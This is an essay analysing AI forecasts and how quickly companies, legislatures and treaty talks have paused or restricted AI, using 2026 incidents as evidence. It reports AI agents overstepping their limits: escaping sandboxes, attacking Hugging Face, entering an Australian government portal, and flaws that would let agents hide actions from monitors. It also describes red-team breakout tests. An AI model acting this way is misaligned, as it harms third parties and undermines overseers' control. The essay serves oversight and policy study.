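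Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says that test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another specialist, had expected AI to speed up research this year by only 15 to 30 per cent. These errors are good reasons to be less confident in the later dates, but weaker reasons to adopt the earliest ones. All three mainly concerned tasks that are easy to check, and the long forecasts depend more on tasks that are hard to check.

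### Results that would change the picture

| Assumption | Indicator | Latest value | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will manage year-long software tasks before 2029 | 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours in spring 2026, doubling about every four months | The doubling time returns to seven months or more on tasks that people have been timed on |
| Test scores carry over to real research | OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours (self-reported) | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March | The rate levels off for similar tasks while test scores keep rising |
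| Progress across the industry is steady | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14–15 points a year | Several companies' public models gain more than 20 points a year for a year or longer |
| AI research has begun to feed itself | Pace of progress at Anthropic, compared with the period before October 2025 | About 1.9 times, with AI the likely main cause | The pace stays near two through 2027 although researchers have much better models |
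| Weak judgement will keep takeoff slow | Usefulness of AI-designed tests to METR's staff | None useful in November 2026 | METR regularly adopts tests that AI designed without help |
| A threshold with a thousandfold margin lasts about six years | Yearly fall in the compute needed for an ability | Threefold to sixtyfold, depending on the measure | New abilities, not just copied ones, become far more than three times cheaper each year |
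| China would need about a year to catch up after a US halt | Lag of the best Chinese models | Six to seven months | Chinese companies keep their pace after losing access to American models and methods |
| AI that beats professionals at all desk work is decades away | Experts' median date | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AI beats strong professionals across several unrelated occupations before 2030 |

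## How fast companies and governments have acted

Whether a restriction arrives in time depends on how quickly companies and governments act, as well as on how quickly AI advances. Until 2026, nearly all the evidence about their speed came from other technologies. It now includes several pauses by AI companies, all of them short.

### Promises to stop if a test shows danger

A conditional pause is the easiest kind to set up, because a company gives up almost nothing until a test finds a dangerous ability.

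The promise is useful only if the tests pick up the ability in time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). How far a model can advance between two tests depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every T days, then in d days it grows by a factor of

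2^(d / T)

With a doubling time of four months, a three-month gap between tests allows a 1.7-fold increase. If progress sped up tenfold, which Davidson thought possible, the same gap would allow a 181-fold increase.

The fourfold rule handles faster progress better than a fixed schedule does because it ties testing to growth in effective compute. At the 2023 rates that Davidson cited, effective compute grew about tenfold a year, so a fourfold increase took seven months. At ten times that pace, it would take about three weeks, and testers would have to finish each round in that time.

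Test results can also be ambiguous, so a company that waits for proof of danger before it stops development may never stop. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help somebody make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established that it would. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability.

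Companies' safety commitments can also depend on what competitors do. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which dropped its 29-month-old promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. OpenAI's policy has had a similar exception since April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

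The defence is reasonable, but in a close race the exceptions could apply most of the time. Anthropic's remaining promise is roughly a surgical pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of Anthropic's change, both companies had stopped some of their work anyway. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI cited the July attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra, so its own danger threshold played some part in the decision.

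| Company | What it stopped | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Held until 28 August | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders, and its riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments |
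| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it restarted both training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

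The incident happened eleven days earlier, on 20 September, so OpenAI needed less than a day to set up this pause. The Future of Life Institute's letter was therefore right that a company can stop almost immediately. But in 2023 nobody could get several companies to want to stop at the same time.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Training resumed once engineers had repaired the flaws and tightened network access. A pause for research on aligning superintelligence would be much harder to end on schedule, because that research lacks the fairly clear end point that security repairs have.

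The pauses also required little sacrifice. OpenAI's two dated pauses total 25 days, or 10 to 20 per cent of an American lead of four to eight months, and the company kept selling its products throughout. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would keep to a pause that lost it the lead.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival that had stopped training in response to OpenAI's pause, and relied on its public statements, would have stayed paused for those 22 days while OpenAI trained. A pause among competitors would require at least that the companies promise notice before restarting and that someone check that they keep that promise.

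### How long it took to notice

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began.

Another incident took longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI discovered this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access and at least ten days after the discovery.

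The next table applies the same formula to both delays and to the three months between tests. It uses doubling times of 120 days (the recent pace of progress), 60 days (twice that pace) and 12 days (ten times that pace).

| Delay | Growth in task length at the recent pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days, to trace the Hugging Face attack | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
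| 84 days, to report the Australian incident | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 128 times |
| 90 days, between scheduled tests | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 181 times |

At the recent pace of AI progress, a government that learned of an incident after 84 days would still face roughly the kind of AI that had caused it, but in a fast takeoff its information would be badly out of date.

These delays may be shorter than is typical, because they come from incidents that somebody eventually found. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says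 it has repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

More reassuringly, in its own tests OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors.

Even 84 days would be quick for a treaty. In Gan's model, the other country has 12 months to discover a breakout that begins on the first day of a pause. If inspectors took 84 days on average, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of discovering it in time, far above the 32 per cent that the model requires. But OpenAI was searching its own records for agents it wanted to find, while inspectors would be searching for a programme that a government wanted to hide, possibly in a building they didn't know about.

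### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that barely covered them. The act came into force in August 2024, 39 months after it was proposed, but its duties apply in stages. American states have passed narrower laws more quickly.

| Law | Proposed | Takes effect | Interval |
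|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans on certain uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for developers of general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

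The two state laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither limits how capable a model may be. New York's legislature passed its bill in about three months, but the governor took another six to negotiate changes and sign it. California's twelve months exclude an earlier attempt, SB 1047, which a legislator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months.

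Lawmakers can be much quicker to postpone a duty than to create one. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the delay became law eight months later, in July 2026. The time it takes to set up a rule and the time the rule holds are therefore connected, because a law that companies find expensive can be weakened before it takes effect.

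New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days, both counted from when the developer learns of it. In the Australian incident, such a deadline could have shortened the time between discovery and report, but not the six to ten weeks before OpenAI noticed.

A national law to halt AI would be more contested than any of these and would also need inspectors. Twelve months seems optimistic for such a law unless there is an emergency.

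### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but officials from both countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

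Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wants the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also wants the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models. These are useful preparations, but they fall far short of limits on training. MIRI's draft treaty lists secure lines of communication among the steps that come before negotiating limits.

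It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, nine weeks after the announcement. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement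 Bessent described covers more kinds of military action, but it came two years later and is known only from his account.

Plans for the incident channel were still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. For comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and had it working 71 days later.

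Governments act faster when they don't need the other side's consent. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump said during the trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so talks can continue. But nothing so far supports the assumption that a treaty limiting AI could follow within a year.

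### How long treaties take and how long they last

People usually cite past treaties as evidence for both assumptions. In the next table, talks start when the formal negotiations that led directly to the agreement began. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that was August 1965, the date of the first American draft, and for the Iran agreement it was October 2013.

| Agreement | From talks to signature or final deal | From talks to taking effect | How long it has lasted |
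|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 35 months | 55 months | 56 years so far |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 9 months | 25 months | Almost 38 years so far |
| New START, limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons | 11 months | 21 months | 15 years, but Russia suspended its participation after 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 21 months | 27 months | 28 months until the United States withdrew |

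Two of the four treaties, New START and the Montreal Protocol, took less than a year to negotiate, so the one-year assumption isn't absurd. But only New START took effect within two years of the start of talks, and both negotiations built on earlier work. American and Russian negotiators could reuse many of the definitions and inspection methods from the original START treaty, which had taken nine years to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol followed a 1985 framework convention, and chemists had warned about damage to the ozone layer as early as 1974. This supports the case for building verification before negotiations begin.

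The Iranian case also shows how a short freeze can give negotiators time for longer talks. In November 2013 they agreed on an interim deal that froze much of Iran's nuclear programme for six months from January 2014. They extended it repeatedly, and it held for two years until the full deal replaced it. Lifland wants to use an American AI pause in much the same way. But the Iranian talks took 21 months to reach a final deal, and an American pause would allow only about a year for talks before China catches up.

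Treaties have lasted without perfect compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the Montreal Protocol had banned, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Detection took more than five years, and the treaty survived because the ozone layer could tolerate the delay, but a five-year violation would probably ruin an AI treaty.

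Good verification has not guaranteed that agreements last, either. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew after electing a president who opposed it. New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty was in force without them for almost six of its fifteen years.

### Why these cases don't give a probability

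One of the four agreements lost a main party within five years. Four cases are too few to compare this 25 per cent rate usefully with Lifland's 35 to 40 per cent for Plan A. Even if the four were a random sample from a large number of similar treaties, one failure in four would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1 to 81 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval).

These agreements are not a random sample, since all of them are famous and all took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The averages depend heavily on which agreements are included. Adding these two would make typical setup times look much longer, and removing the Iran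 deal would make typical lifetimes look much longer.

The cases also differ from AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up. A country that halted AI would be giving up a technology that its companies already sell and its army wants. But AI chips come from very few factories, which might make them easier to control than some of the materials covered by older treaties. It is hard to say how far these differences would offset each other.

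The table still rules out the strong claims that rivals never keep agreements for long and that they can be relied on to bring one into force within a year.

### Acting in an emergency

Governments have sometimes acted much faster than this. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second to crash in under five months. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so two days later. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until regulators approved a repair. This conditional pause worked, and it had a clear trigger, an agency that already had the authority to act, and a defined test for resuming flights.

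The grounding also came late. After the first crash, American regulators estimated that without a repair the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. They knew about the danger but didn't think they had to ground the planes yet. Any conditional pause on AI could fail in the same way.

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Eleven days later, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for four weeks. The regulator could act because a privacy law was already in place, but it had no comparable power over OpenAI's laboratory research.

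Governments have also paused research. In October 2014, about four months after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. Officials planned to resume funding once they had a system for reviewing such work, which took them 38 months to produce. Officials could start the pause quickly because the researchers, unlike the leading AI companies, depended on public money.

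Rivals can stop quickly as well. In August 1958 the United States offered to suspend nuclear tests from the end of October, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. The moratorium lasted 34 months without a treaty or inspectors, longer than Gan's main example would support. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing almost without warning and exploded dozens of bombs in about two months. The Soviet Union had evidently prepared during the pause, and its sudden return to testing was close to the breakout Gan describes.

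In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union needed only ten days of talks in Moscow to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It took effect that October, less than three months after the talks opened. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened all of them. They also made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty negotiated that quickly would probably have to leave out small training runs and research, because countries would struggle to agree on how to inspect those too.
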